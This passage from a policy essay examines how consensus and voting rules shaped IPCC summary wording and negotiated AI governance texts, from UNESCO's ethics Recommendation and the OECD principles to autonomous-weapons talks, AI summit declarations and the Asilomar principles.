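The 2014 mitigation summary also lost three figures, containing ten panels, that showed greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Hughes counts four deleted figures. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had to meet targets for cutting emissions. By 2014, governments were negotiating its replacement, the Paris Agreement, and many developed countries wanted to reconsider which countries belonged in each group. Some fast-growing developing countries feared that negotiators would use figures based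 on income against them.

A contact group spent three days on the problem without resolving it. Governments then deleted the figures, the related paragraphs and the references to the relevant parts of the full volume. Some authors published the figures in the journal *Science*, and Robert Stavins, who had drafted the section on international cooperation, posted the deleted text on a blog. Specialists could find the material, but a policymaker who read only the summary would not have known that governments had disputed it.

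Both boxes presented findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Governments considered them about seven months apart under the same no-objection rule, but one grew by a third after long discussion and the other was dropped. The rule alone cannot explain the difference. The boxes were worded differently, the synthesis session took place closer to the Paris negotiations, and different people were in charge. Mach and colleagues think good chairing matters a great deal, though one of them, Field, co-chaired the group whose box survived.

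### Adding text to reach agreement

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) shows why summaries tend to grow. It records the session in Interlaken, Switzerland, where governments approved the latest synthesis summary. Its publisher is the only organisation allowed to report from these meetings.

One draft passage gave carbon dioxide emissions for 1990 to 2019. India and five other countries also wanted the figure for 1850 to 1989, when developed countries produced most of the emissions. New Zealand, the United States and Australia wanted to emphasise how much emissions had accelerated since 1990. The final text gave both figures, 58% of historical emissions for the earlier period and 42% for the later one. The addition made the passage more informative, and no country had to give up its point.

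Later, Germany and others wanted to say more about the limits of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at power plants and factories and buries it. Saudi Arabia replied that any extra text should also cover the benefits. The authors solved this by adding a footnote with a whole paragraph from an earlier summary that covered both the limits and the benefits.

This differs from what the law of the least ambitious programme predicts, because a reluctant government often got an extra sentence rather than a weaker one. But longer summaries are harder to use. The 2022 mitigation summary grew by 22 pages, from 31 to 53 by Hughes's count and from 41 to 63 according to Climate Home News, which evidently used a different version. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted it to be long, because journalists and ministers find short messages easier to use.

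Adding text does not resolve disagreements about whether to include something at all. In 2023 France proposed a figure tracing the causes of warming from emissions to rising temperatures. Fifteen other countries spoke in favour, and Saudi Arabia, India and China spoke against. India suggested adding a second figure on historical and regional emissions, but a huddle could not agree, and the summary included neither. Of the 19 governments that took a side, 84% supported France's proposal, so it might have passed at an 80% threshold, depending on the governments that said nothing.

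Governments could find it harder to delete existing text. India asked to remove a sentence saying that carbon dioxide levels were higher than at any time in at least two million years. Nineteen countries and two observer organisations objected, and the sentence stayed unchanged. Much of the draft was based on summaries that governments had already approved, so those defending a sentence could often point out that everyone had accepted it before.

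Relying on earlier text also kept new material out. The synthesis could not include anything on the emissions of armed forces, for example, because the earlier reports had not covered them. A synthesis is supposed to summarise existing reports, so this reliance on earlier text came from the task as well as from the consensus rule.

### Vaguer, weaker and more precise wording

De Pryck reports a common criticism that governments insert vague terms and caveats until statements become too generic, but she also says most of their comments make the summary clearer. The 2023 record contains examples of both.

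Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions", but Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors instead proposed that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones, which governments approved. The approved wording doesn't specify which technologies are cheaper, and it replaces "is" with "may" and "many regions" with "some regions and sectors". An oil exporter that plans to capture carbon from its power stations can accept this wording as easily as a country that is replacing its power stations with wind farms.

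A comparison of drafts like the one by Mach and colleagues would show only that the passage had gained a sentence about costs, because Denmark's sentence was not in the draft. A researcher needs a record of what delegates proposed during the meeting to see that the new sentence was a vaguer substitute for Denmark's.

The summary still covered the subject in part. According to Climate Home News' *Governments battle over carbon removal and renewables in IPCC report*, the same paragraph mentions "sustained decreases" in the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. Governments also agreed to say elsewhere that solar and wind could contribute a great deal to cutting emissions.

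Another dispute concerned a sentence in the draft that named carbon dioxide and methane, in brackets, as the main greenhouse gases behind global warming. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted the bracketed names removed. Togo and Niger supported wording that showed which gas mattered more, because it would help countries with few resources set priorities. The compromise made the sentence vaguer by removing the names, but added a footnote with the exact contribution of each gas, which readers who skip footnotes would miss.

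Governments can also weaken a statement without making it vague. During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Hughes counted seven attempts by Saudi Arabia to add the word "unabated" to sentences about emissions. Cutting unabated fossil fuels is a smaller demand than cutting all fossil fuels, because a country can keep burning coal if it captures enough of the carbon. But the summary explains the term in a footnote, which is reproduced in *Aspiring to consensus*, a set of slides by the chair of the IPCC (Skea, 2025). The footnote gives capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide as an example of abatement, and a plant that captures 30% would fall well short of that.

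Some changes made the 2023 text more precise and more alarming. The European Union complained that the draft gave only a wide range for the warming that current policies would cause. The final version added a best estimate of 3.2°C, close to the upper end of the range of 2.2–3.5°C. In several places, delegates also replaced "strong" emissions cuts with "deep, rapid and sustained" ones, although the difference between "strong" and "deep" is hard to define.

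### Who is there to object

A no-objection rule gives every government the same formal power, but a government can use it only if it has a delegate present. Hughes examined attendance at the sessions that approved five synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who could not be in two contact groups at once. In the sessions on the three most recent volumes, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

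Participation became more uneven as meetings ran late. The 2023 session ended 49 hours after its scheduled close. By the last day, no African delegates were left, and Brazil's delegate warned that his departure would leave nobody from South America. The remaining delegates informally agreed to avoid changing the text unless they had to, because changes would be unfair to those who had left. When the drafting team proposed replacing a list of vulnerable regions with a general phrase, several countries objected that the small island states on the list were no longer there to defend their inclusion.

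Governments can also stay silent and let another government object. An observer from the charity ActionAid told Climate Home News that in 2022 the United States said nothing on carbon capture and seemed happy to let Saudi Arabia "be the bad guys". A record of who spoke may therefore understate how many governments opposed a sentence.

### Caution among the scientists

Some of the cautious language in IPCC summaries comes from the scientists. The best-known example is the 2007 report's estimates of future sea-level rise, which the climate scientist James Hansen thought were far too low (De Pryck and Hulme 2022, *Scientific Consensus-seeking*). New but uncertain research suggested that ice sheets might break up faster than expected, and Hansen argued that the need for consensus had led the chapter's authors to discount it. The authors had to agree among themselves before any government saw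 the summary.

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that this was part of a pattern. They compared earlier projections with what had since happened and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes, while overestimates were less common. They attributed this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger. They did not use a random sample of projections, so their results don't show how often such underestimates occur.

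In 2019, Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the IPCC's standard terms for uncertainty, such as "medium confidence" and "likely" (a probability of at least 66%), in its 2013 volume on physical science. They found that the average level of confidence was only medium. The researchers called the tone remarkably conservative and blamed the IPCC's own guidance, the complexity of the research and exposure to political controversy. But the tone was too cautious only if the evidence justified more confidence, which a count of terms cannot establish.

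Both studies concern caution that can arise without line-by-line approval. If the draft already contains a modest estimate, governments may approve it unchanged, and comparing drafts will show no effect from the approval process. Replacing consensus with a majority vote among governments would not have made the estimate bolder.

Cautious wording can be precise. Skea quotes a 2014 sentence about emissions pathways with an "at least about as likely as not" chance of keeping warming under 2°C. The sentence is painful to read, but "about as likely as not" is defined as a probability between 33% and 66%, so a reader who knows the definition can work out what the sentence rules out.

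The IPCC became more definite about the causes of climate change despite needing consensus. In 1995 governments agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken a finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but "very likely" stayed. In 2021 governments agreed that "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Oil exporters could have blocked that sentence but did not. A majority might have approved equally strong wording some years earlier, but there is no way to check.

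### Recording a disagreement

Governments that cannot agree on a passage can have their differing views recorded instead of making the wording vague or deleting it. The IPCC (1998), in its governing principles, tells members to make every effort to reach consensus on a report. If they judge consensus impossible, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific, technical and economic disagreements go in the report, and those about policy or procedure go in the minutes of the session. According to Hughes, the rule dates from 1991.

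Skea gives two examples from the 2007 mitigation summary. One sentence said that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 16% in 2005, if carbon prices were high enough. A footnote said that Austria could not agree with it. In another footnote, Tuvalu questioned a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects and cited the page of the full report which said costs rise significantly once the value of the land is included. Both sentences remained as specific as before, and readers could see who disagreed and, in Tuvalu's case, why.

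Governments can record objections in the minutes, which are much less visible than the summary. When governments approved a report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' climate pledges, and the United States recorded that its approval of the summary was not an endorsement of all the findings. Neither statement appears in the summary.

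De Pryck and Hulme say that governments rarely use the option of formal dissent, but there seems to be no published count. One reason, according to De Pryck, is that delegates don't like being named in a summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes. The prospect of being named can make a lone objector give up. In 1995 Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to text on the physical science, but withdrew its objection to one sentence when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

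Another reason is that a government can often get more by holding out. In 2023 Brazil objected to new text on electric vehicles because it did not mention biofuels, which are the more practical option in some countries. The chair, Hoesung Lee, cited the rule and offered to put Brazil's comment in the minutes rather than the summary. Brazil said this was not enough, and the authors then added a sentence to the summary on the benefits of sustainable biofuels.

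The chair could have insisted, since the rule does not require the objecting government's consent. But the whole group must first judge that consensus is impossible, and adding one sentence was quicker than arguing about that late in the week. The added sentence also kept named dissent out of the summary, which makes the summary easier to present as supported by every government.

Recording differences works less well when large groups of countries are on both sides. In the 2014 dispute over income groups, a footnote might have had to list many governments and summarise their negotiating positions. Opponents objected because they expected other countries to cite the figures in the climate talks, and a footnote would not have prevented that.

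A footnote can describe a disagreement without naming the governments involved, so no delegation has to explain to its own government why it was named. The 2022 impacts summary uses the term "ecosystem-based adaptation", which covers measures such as restoring wetlands to reduce flooding. Some governments prefer the broader term "nature-based solutions", which others distrust. Skea reproduces a footnote describing the broader term as the subject of ongoing debate, with critics worried that it might lead people to think nature alone can solve climate change.

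## AI principles negotiated by governments

IPCC delegates can't change a finding if the scientists show that the change contradicts the full report. Delegates who negotiate AI principles have more freedom, because a principle concerns what people ought to do and no underlying scientific report limits what governments may write. If consensus procedures weaken texts, AI principles therefore have less protection than IPCC findings.

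### UNESCO: from expert draft to adopted text

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is the most useful case, because the expert draft, the adopted text and an official account of the negotiation are all available. In 2020, 24 independent experts wrote a text, consulted the public and revised it into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), 48 member states then sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into a new draft. Delegates from 102 member states negotiated over that draft in April and June 2021. Between the two sessions, they spent more than 40 hours in informal talks, going through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

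UNESCO's constitution allows its General Conference to adopt a recommendation by simple majority. Delegates sought consensus anyway and adopted the text by acclamation in November 2021. The table shows some of the clearest changes between the experts' draft and the adopted text.

| Subject | Expert draft, 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries' duty to poorer ones | "obligation of solidarity" | "responsibility of solidarity" | Softer |
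| Reducing bias | "all efforts" | "all reasonable efforts" | Softer |
| Personal data | "the highest level of data security" | "an appropriate level of data protection" | Softer |
| Monopolies | "regulate and intervene" | "promote competitive markets" | Softer |
| Opening impact assessments to the public | Required of public authorities | Not limited to public authorities, but only "where appropriate" | Wider but softer |
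| Index comparing AI ethics policies | UNESCO could publish one | Absent | Removed |
| International legal framework for cooperation | States should develop one | Absent | Removed |
| Unfair decisions by algorithms | "a possibility to have a remedy" | "Effective remedy should be available" | Stronger |
| Decisions that need a final human say | Those about life and death | Also those "irreversible or difficult to reverse" | Stronger |
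| Government systems that would violate human rights law | Assess the problem | Assess it and "prohibit its use" | Stronger |
| Whistle-blowers | Absent | Oversight should include protecting them | Added |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Absent | AI "should not be used" for either | Added |

These rows are examples, so the number of softer and stronger changes in the table doesn't measure the balance across the whole text. They do show that both kinds were common. The verbs alone would suggest that governments had diluted the draft, but the prohibitions alone would suggest that they had strengthened it.

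Some of the softening clearly brought the text closer to existing commitments. The experts' draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was behind a decision. Some governments wanted to recognise only rights already in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Delegates agreed to keep the language of rights for privacy, but to drop it for access to information and for being told about algorithms. This is a fairly clear case of status-quo wording, because delegates called something a right only if an older text already did.

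The same paragraph nevertheless gained new provisions. People "should be fully informed" when an algorithm makes or informs a decision. They should be able to learn the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. If a government followed these provisions, they would probably help someone refused a welfare payment more than the bare right in the draft would.

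In other places governments replaced a specific term with a general one. The draft's lists of prohibited grounds for discrimination included "sexual orientation and gender identity". Delegates could not settle the lists in April, and the version they later agreed on leaves out both terms but ends with "any other grounds". Governments that protect gay people and those that prosecute them can therefore disagree about whether the list covers sexual orientation. The experts had also wanted to ensure that AI strategies were not "guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition". In the adopted text, the aim is instead for national strategies to be "guided by ethical principles", and no government would deny that its own strategy is.

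The draft Recommendation included "weaponization" in its list of ethical issues, but the adopted version has "dual use" instead, a broader term for technology with both civilian and military uses. The search for consensus may not have caused this change, because governments also added a sentence limiting the Recommendation to matters within UNESCO's mandate, which covers education, science and culture but not arms control.

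### Why some provisions grew stronger

At UNESCO, a government that wanted to change the draft AI principles had to win support for its amendment, whereas at the IPCC, one government can hold up a sentence because every government must agree to it. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, the chair admitted only amendments that dealt with substance, mattered greatly to the country proposing them and preserved the text's effectiveness. Many delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. The chair also refused late amendments, including Russia's on impact assessments.

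So the existing draft was the default, and governments that wanted to weaken it had to win agreement for their changes. Iran and Russia tried and failed to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights over local customs, and Russia objected unsuccessfully to the term "gender diversity". The report repeatedly describes delegates rejecting such proposals "by consensus", although the government that made the proposal evidently disagreed. This rule was looser than the IPCC's no-objection consensus, and it protected the bold sentences already in the draft, as Hovi and Sprinz's reasoning about vetoes would suggest.

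The Recommendation's lack of legal force also helped governments agree on firmer content. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, partly because the text bound nobody and each country's laws would apply anyway. Russia later proposed that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was obvious, but they agreed, and the phrase appears in the preamble of UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version that delegates approved in June. When delegates discussed the next paragraph, on the role of companies, they cited the new phrase as a reason not to weaken the wording too much.

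That bargain makes the strongest provisions hard to interpret. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes that the states that adopted the sentence against mass surveillance include some known to use AI for that purpose. They may have accepted it because nobody could enforce it, or because the text does not define "mass surveillance", so a government can describe its cameras as ordinary policing. The sentence probably constrains governments less than its wording suggests, though critics of such a government can still cite it as a commitment that government made.

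The text that UNESCO adopted also comes close to the invented principle on testing before release. It calls for developers and suppliers to test an AI system broadly before putting it on the market if the system might endanger human rights. The experts' draft had no such sentence. But a company can comply by testing its own product and keeping the results private, because the adopted text omits the two parts of the principle that a developer would most resist, testing by an independent laboratory and publication of the results.

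Seven governments (Russia, Iran, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan, Poland and Morocco) asked the rapporteur to record concerns or preferences, none of which the Recommendation mentions. Singapore, for instance, worried that sharing code or datasets without saying who would receive them could harm privacy and security. Japan did not want to close the discussion on whether AI systems could ever have legal personality.

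The record usually shows which governments lost an argument, but not which ones first proposed the stronger provisions. UNESCO's staff had revised the draft before delegates met, so some of the additions may have come from written comments rather than bargaining. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and attended only as an observer. It might have changed the text considerably if it had had a vote and a seat at every informal session.

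### The OECD AI Principles in 2019 and 2024

The OECD has a stricter formal rule than UNESCO. Its founding convention requires all members to agree to a recommendation, although a member can abstain and let the others go ahead. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. An expert group of more than 50 people from companies, unions, universities and governments met four times to prepare for the drafting. A committee of government representatives then wrote the text, which ministers adopted in May 2019.

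The OECD's published history of its AI principles gives the dates of the steps toward adoption but not the positions governments took, so it can't show what they removed during negotiation. Comparing the original principles with the revision that ministers adopted in May 2024 is more useful. This comparison can show whether a text that needs everyone's agreement can still be changed after adoption, but not what a lower threshold would have produced, because both versions passed under the same rule.

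In 2024, the OECD added to its AI principles a duty to address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" while respecting freedom of expression. It also extended safeguards to cover misuse, whether intentional or not, and added environmental sustainability to the aims. The most concrete addition is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways, although the mechanisms for this need be in place only "as appropriate".

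The section on transparency became both more detailed and more conditional. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. In 2024, governments extended this information to everyone affected by a system and added the sources of data to it, but they also added the qualifier "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an outcome should still get information that enables them to do so, but the text no longer specifies what that information must contain.

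Under the 2019 wording, a customer refused a loan by a bank's AI could expect a plain account of the reasons. Under the 2024 wording, the bank might say that such an account is not feasible for its model and offer something else. The practical difference is limited because the 2019 version already asked only for information "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. The new condition may also have little to do with reluctant governments. The models that became common between 2019 and 2024 are harder to explain than a credit-scoring formula, and governments deciding by majority vote might have added the same words.

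Governments changed another phrase without obviously strengthening or weakening it. Their example of a safeguard was "capacity for human determination" in 2019, and they changed it to "capacity for human agency and oversight" in 2024. The new wording could allow more automation, because a person who oversees a decision may only watch and intervene rather than make it. However, "agency" may cover much of what "determination" did.

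Governments kept all five principles and most of their qualifications, and removed almost no text. They moved the passages on traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability and expanded them there. This resembles the IPCC's habit of reaching agreement by adding text. Members could also accept the additions easily, since few governments in 2024 wanted to oppose measures against disinformation or a requirement that AI systems can be switched off.

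OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the updated principles. UNESCO's Recommendation rejects particular uses of AI, which the OECD's principles do not, even though UNESCO's membership is four times as large and politically far more varied. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broader consensus simply produced weaker texts. The purposes of the two organisations probably explain more of the difference than their decision rules do, since the OECD wanted to encourage innovation as well as trust, while the experts who wrote UNESCO's draft set out to write about ethics.

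### Autonomous weapons under two rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, in two forums with different decision rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by no-objection consensus. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. Comparing the two forums is about as close as AI governance comes to testing two decision thresholds on the same subject.

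| Text | How governments adopted it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | No-objection consensus | Existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them |
| General Assembly resolution 78/241, 2023 | 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions | Concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and a request for a report on governments' views |
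| CCW mandate, November 2026 | No-objection consensus | Further talks on an instrument whose legal force remains open |

The first of the 11 guiding principles restates the status quo, because the laws of war already applied to every weapon. The principle on responsibility rests on the idea that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A government that wants a person to approve each strike can accept that, and so can one that wants a commander to switch on a system and let it choose its targets for a day. Under the principles, human interaction with the weapons "may take various forms", and none of the 11 prohibits any weapon.

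The General Assembly's resolution is more explicit about the dangers than the CCW principles, which mention proliferation and the risk that terrorists might acquire such weapons. The Assembly added the risk of an arms race between states. Russia voted against the resolution but could not veto it, because it needed only a majority of those voting. The resolution doesn't prohibit any weapon either, although it won 152 votes and its sponsors could have lost dozens of supporters and still passed something more demanding. They presumably wanted wide agreement even without the threat of a veto, since a ban matters little if the countries that build the weapons ignore it.

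The review conference of November 2026, which was meant to decide whether to begin negotiating a binding treaty, shows what the veto can do. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour. If all 98 were among the convention's 128 parties, support was 77%, enough to meet most of the supermajority thresholds that medical panels use, but not an 80% threshold.

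Russian objections defeated a proposal for a treaty mandate at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which ended on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to complete a treaty within a year. The conference instead asked governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

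This outcome combines all three effects attributed to high thresholds. It omits the requirement for a binding treaty. It uses the vague word "instrument", which Austria can cite to argue for a treaty and Russia to argue for a declaration. And it leaves existing law unchanged until the parties agree. The parties also wrote the consensus rule into the new mandate, so the same objection can block the next proposal.

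Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weaker agreement. Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny both name Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States. Both accounts can be true, because governments that share an objection can leave it to one of them to raise, as happens at the IPCC.

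One weakness of comparing the two forums is that a General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, while the mandate that failed in Geneva would have led to binding law. Governments that tolerate strong wording in a recommendation might oppose the same wording in binding law under any voting rule. Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to the Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, or negotiate among themselves, but Russia would have no duty to follow the resulting treaty.

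### A treaty that lets each state choose

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, found another way to handle a persistent disagreement. Its Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Non-European countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States and some others wanted to limit it to public bodies, while the European Union wanted companies included.

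The treaty requires each party to address the risks that companies create, in a manner consistent with the treaty's purpose, and to state publicly how it will do so. A government can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must apply the principles and obligations to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.

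The second option is vague enough to cover almost any policy, from a strict AI law to reliance on voluntary codes. Unlike with ordinary vague wording, such as Russia's use of "instrument", each state declares its choice, so anyone can look up whether a given government has accepted the full obligations for companies. Each state's parliament and courts can also discuss its choice.

When each state decides how to regulate its own companies, two companies selling the same product in different countries may face different duties under one treaty. A headline calling the treaty a shared standard for AI would mislead readers about this difference. Human rights groups had wanted the same rules for companies and governments. This method also works only where states can cooperate despite following different rules. They can do that when regulating their own companies, but a treaty banning a weapon loses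 much of its value if each party may choose whether to keep the weapon.

The treaty also has explicit exemptions, so readers can at least see what it leaves out. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

The formal voting threshold probably does not explain the compromise. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds majority, and the non-European countries have no vote on the committee. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so any state could stay out whatever the voting rule. The European negotiators therefore had a reason to accommodate the United States even though it could not have blocked the text, and the United States signed on the first day.

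### Declarations that governments can decline

Governments lack even a formal veto over declarations at AI summits. The host circulates a text, and each government decides whether to sign it. If a reluctant government can stay out, Underdal's law no longer limits the text to what the least enthusiastic party will accept, and a smaller group should be able to agree on something more ambitious.

The first declaration came from the summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which was notable for such a varied group. They were less firm about what developers should do. Developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which they should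 meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The signatories also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about dangerous capabilities, which a company could claim to provide whether it published everything or very little.

At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration, while China, India and dozens of others signed. The remaining signatories did not use the opportunity to write firmer safety commitments. The declaration called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which few governments or companies would openly oppose. It differed from the Bletchley Declaration mainly in its choice of subjects, giving more attention to access for poorer countries, market concentration and AI's energy use.

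The two governments that refused to sign had different complaints. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain said it wanted a more specific text, so its refusal does not fit a simple picture of reluctant states holding the others back.

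The United States, which had not endorsed the Paris declaration, was among the more than 80 countries that endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The New Delhi text relied on voluntary initiatives and set no binding requirements. The commitments in both declarations were general, so the participation of the United States seems to have made little difference to how specific they were.

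Losing a signatory might do so little to strengthen the text for at least two reasons. Hosts want many signatures because a text with 60 looks better than one with 15. The draft therefore still has to suit the most hesitant government that might sign. Governments may also refuse only at the end, after the others have made concessions to keep them, by which time it may be too late to take those back. The same may have happened with the Arms Trade Treaty.

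But the three summits had different hosts, and each host chose its own theme. The British government wanted to talk about extreme risks, while the French and Indian governments wanted to talk about wider benefits. Governments negotiated the wording largely in private, so without the successive drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the Paris text would have been just as general if the United States had never been invited.

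The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, had far fewer signatories. According to The Next Web's report that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

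The agreement covers a narrower subject than the summit declarations, and its commitments are more concrete. The signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Critics object that it has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Without a deadline, a company that has arranged no outside testing can say that it still intends to. And because there are no common limits, if two companies find the same dangerous capability in their models, one can release its model and the other can withhold it without either breaking the agreement.

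In the Call's defence, outsiders can check whether a company has let anyone test its models or reported an incident, but not whether it has kept a promise to be trustworthy. A first agreement can also establish testing and reporting and leave the limits for later, when companies and governments know more about what the tests measure. A stricter text might have had too few signatories to make sharing alerts worthwhile, since a warning system is more useful when more developers take part.

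This defence works better for the alerts than for the testing. A group of 16 volunteers, with the largest objectors absent, still settled on wording close to the "appropriate testing" that suited the imaginary committee of eleven. No outside government made them add "where appropriate". The signatories included the companies that would undergo the tests, and those companies had their own reasons to keep control over when testing was appropriate.

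## AI principles written by expert groups

Experts who write AI principles have no government instructions to follow, so in theory they can be bolder than diplomats. Their organisers choose the participants, write the first list of principles and decide what counts as agreement, which gives them more control than the chair of an intergovernmental meeting has.

### The 2017 Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 to find out whether researchers and companies shared a vision for AI. According to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read reports on AI's opportunities and dangers and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology. They shortened the list by looking for overlaps and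 simplifying. They then surveyed the attendees and heavily revised the list in response to their suggestions.

At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, proposed several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all the participants about each version. The published list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

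Looking for overlaps favours familiar ideas before anyone votes. The competing versions could also have given vague wording an advantage. Suppose one version calls for independent tests of AI systems and another calls for appropriate tests. Most supporters of the first version can accept the second, but many supporters of the second don't want independent tests. If 70% support the specific version and 95% support the vague one, only the vague one meets a 90% threshold. Under simple majority rule, both would pass, and the organisers could publish the specific one.

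Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by an attendee, calls most of the principles that small groups discussed before the final survey "generic platitudes", such as the idea that everyone should benefit from AI. If the drafts were already this vague, the final vote did not cause most of the vagueness, though the organisers may have written general statements because they hoped for wide agreement. People at the blogger's table settled their differences calmly, but a companion reported that people at other tables nearly came to blows, over disagreements that readers can't identify from the final list.

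There seems to be no public record of the rejected versions or their levels of support. Conference policy discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what, and the Future of Life Institute posted talks only if the speakers approved. Without these figures, nobody can apply a lower threshold to the same answers, as Webbe and colleagues did with medical outcomes. For example, if the survey included a ban on autonomous weapons and 85% supported it, the 90% threshold removed it and an 80% threshold would have kept it. If only 30% supported it, it would have failed under majority rule too. If the survey never included a ban, the threshold could have mattered only by discouraging someone from proposing one.

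### What the 23 principles rule out

Some of the principles rule out very little. Under one, AI systems should be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". "Who can object to the safety one?" asked Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the list, in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He supported the list as a consolidation of earlier proposals, but thought that key words such as "beneficial" still needed definitions.

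Lin also questioned the principle that efforts to reduce AI risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Suppose a pessimist thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and an optimist thinks the chance is one in a hundred million. With about eight billion people alive, the pessimist's expected death toll is 800 million and the optimist's is 80. Both can support the principle because it ties policy to the size of the risk without specifying that size, but the pessimist would want emergency measures and the optimist would want almost nothing done.

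The "Capability Caution" principle begins by acknowledging disagreement ("There being no consensus") and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Two computer scientists who signed it interpreted it differently. Roman Yampolskiy said that safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Dan Weld agreed that scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions, but worried that the principle implied an imminent danger from superhuman AI. He thought this distracted from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

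So the sentence is vague about which research deserves priority, but anyone who follows it cannot plan on AI never surpassing people. They are not equally barred from planning on AI surpassing people soon. This difference somewhat favors Yampolskiy's position and may explain Weld's discomfort. Readers can also learn from the sentence that the experts disagreed, but not how many took each side.

The weapons principle reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld complained that it lacks "any operational form", because each country in a race can blame the other and keep improving its weapons. Both a government that builds autonomous weapons and a campaigner who wants to ban them can accept the principle.

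In 2015 the institute released an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Researchers who disagreed with the letter could decline to sign it, whereas at Asilomar slightly more than a tenth of participants could block a principle. The weaker wording of the 2017 principles is consistent with a minority having opposed a ban, but the organisers might also have chosen it to attract people who had refused to sign the letter.

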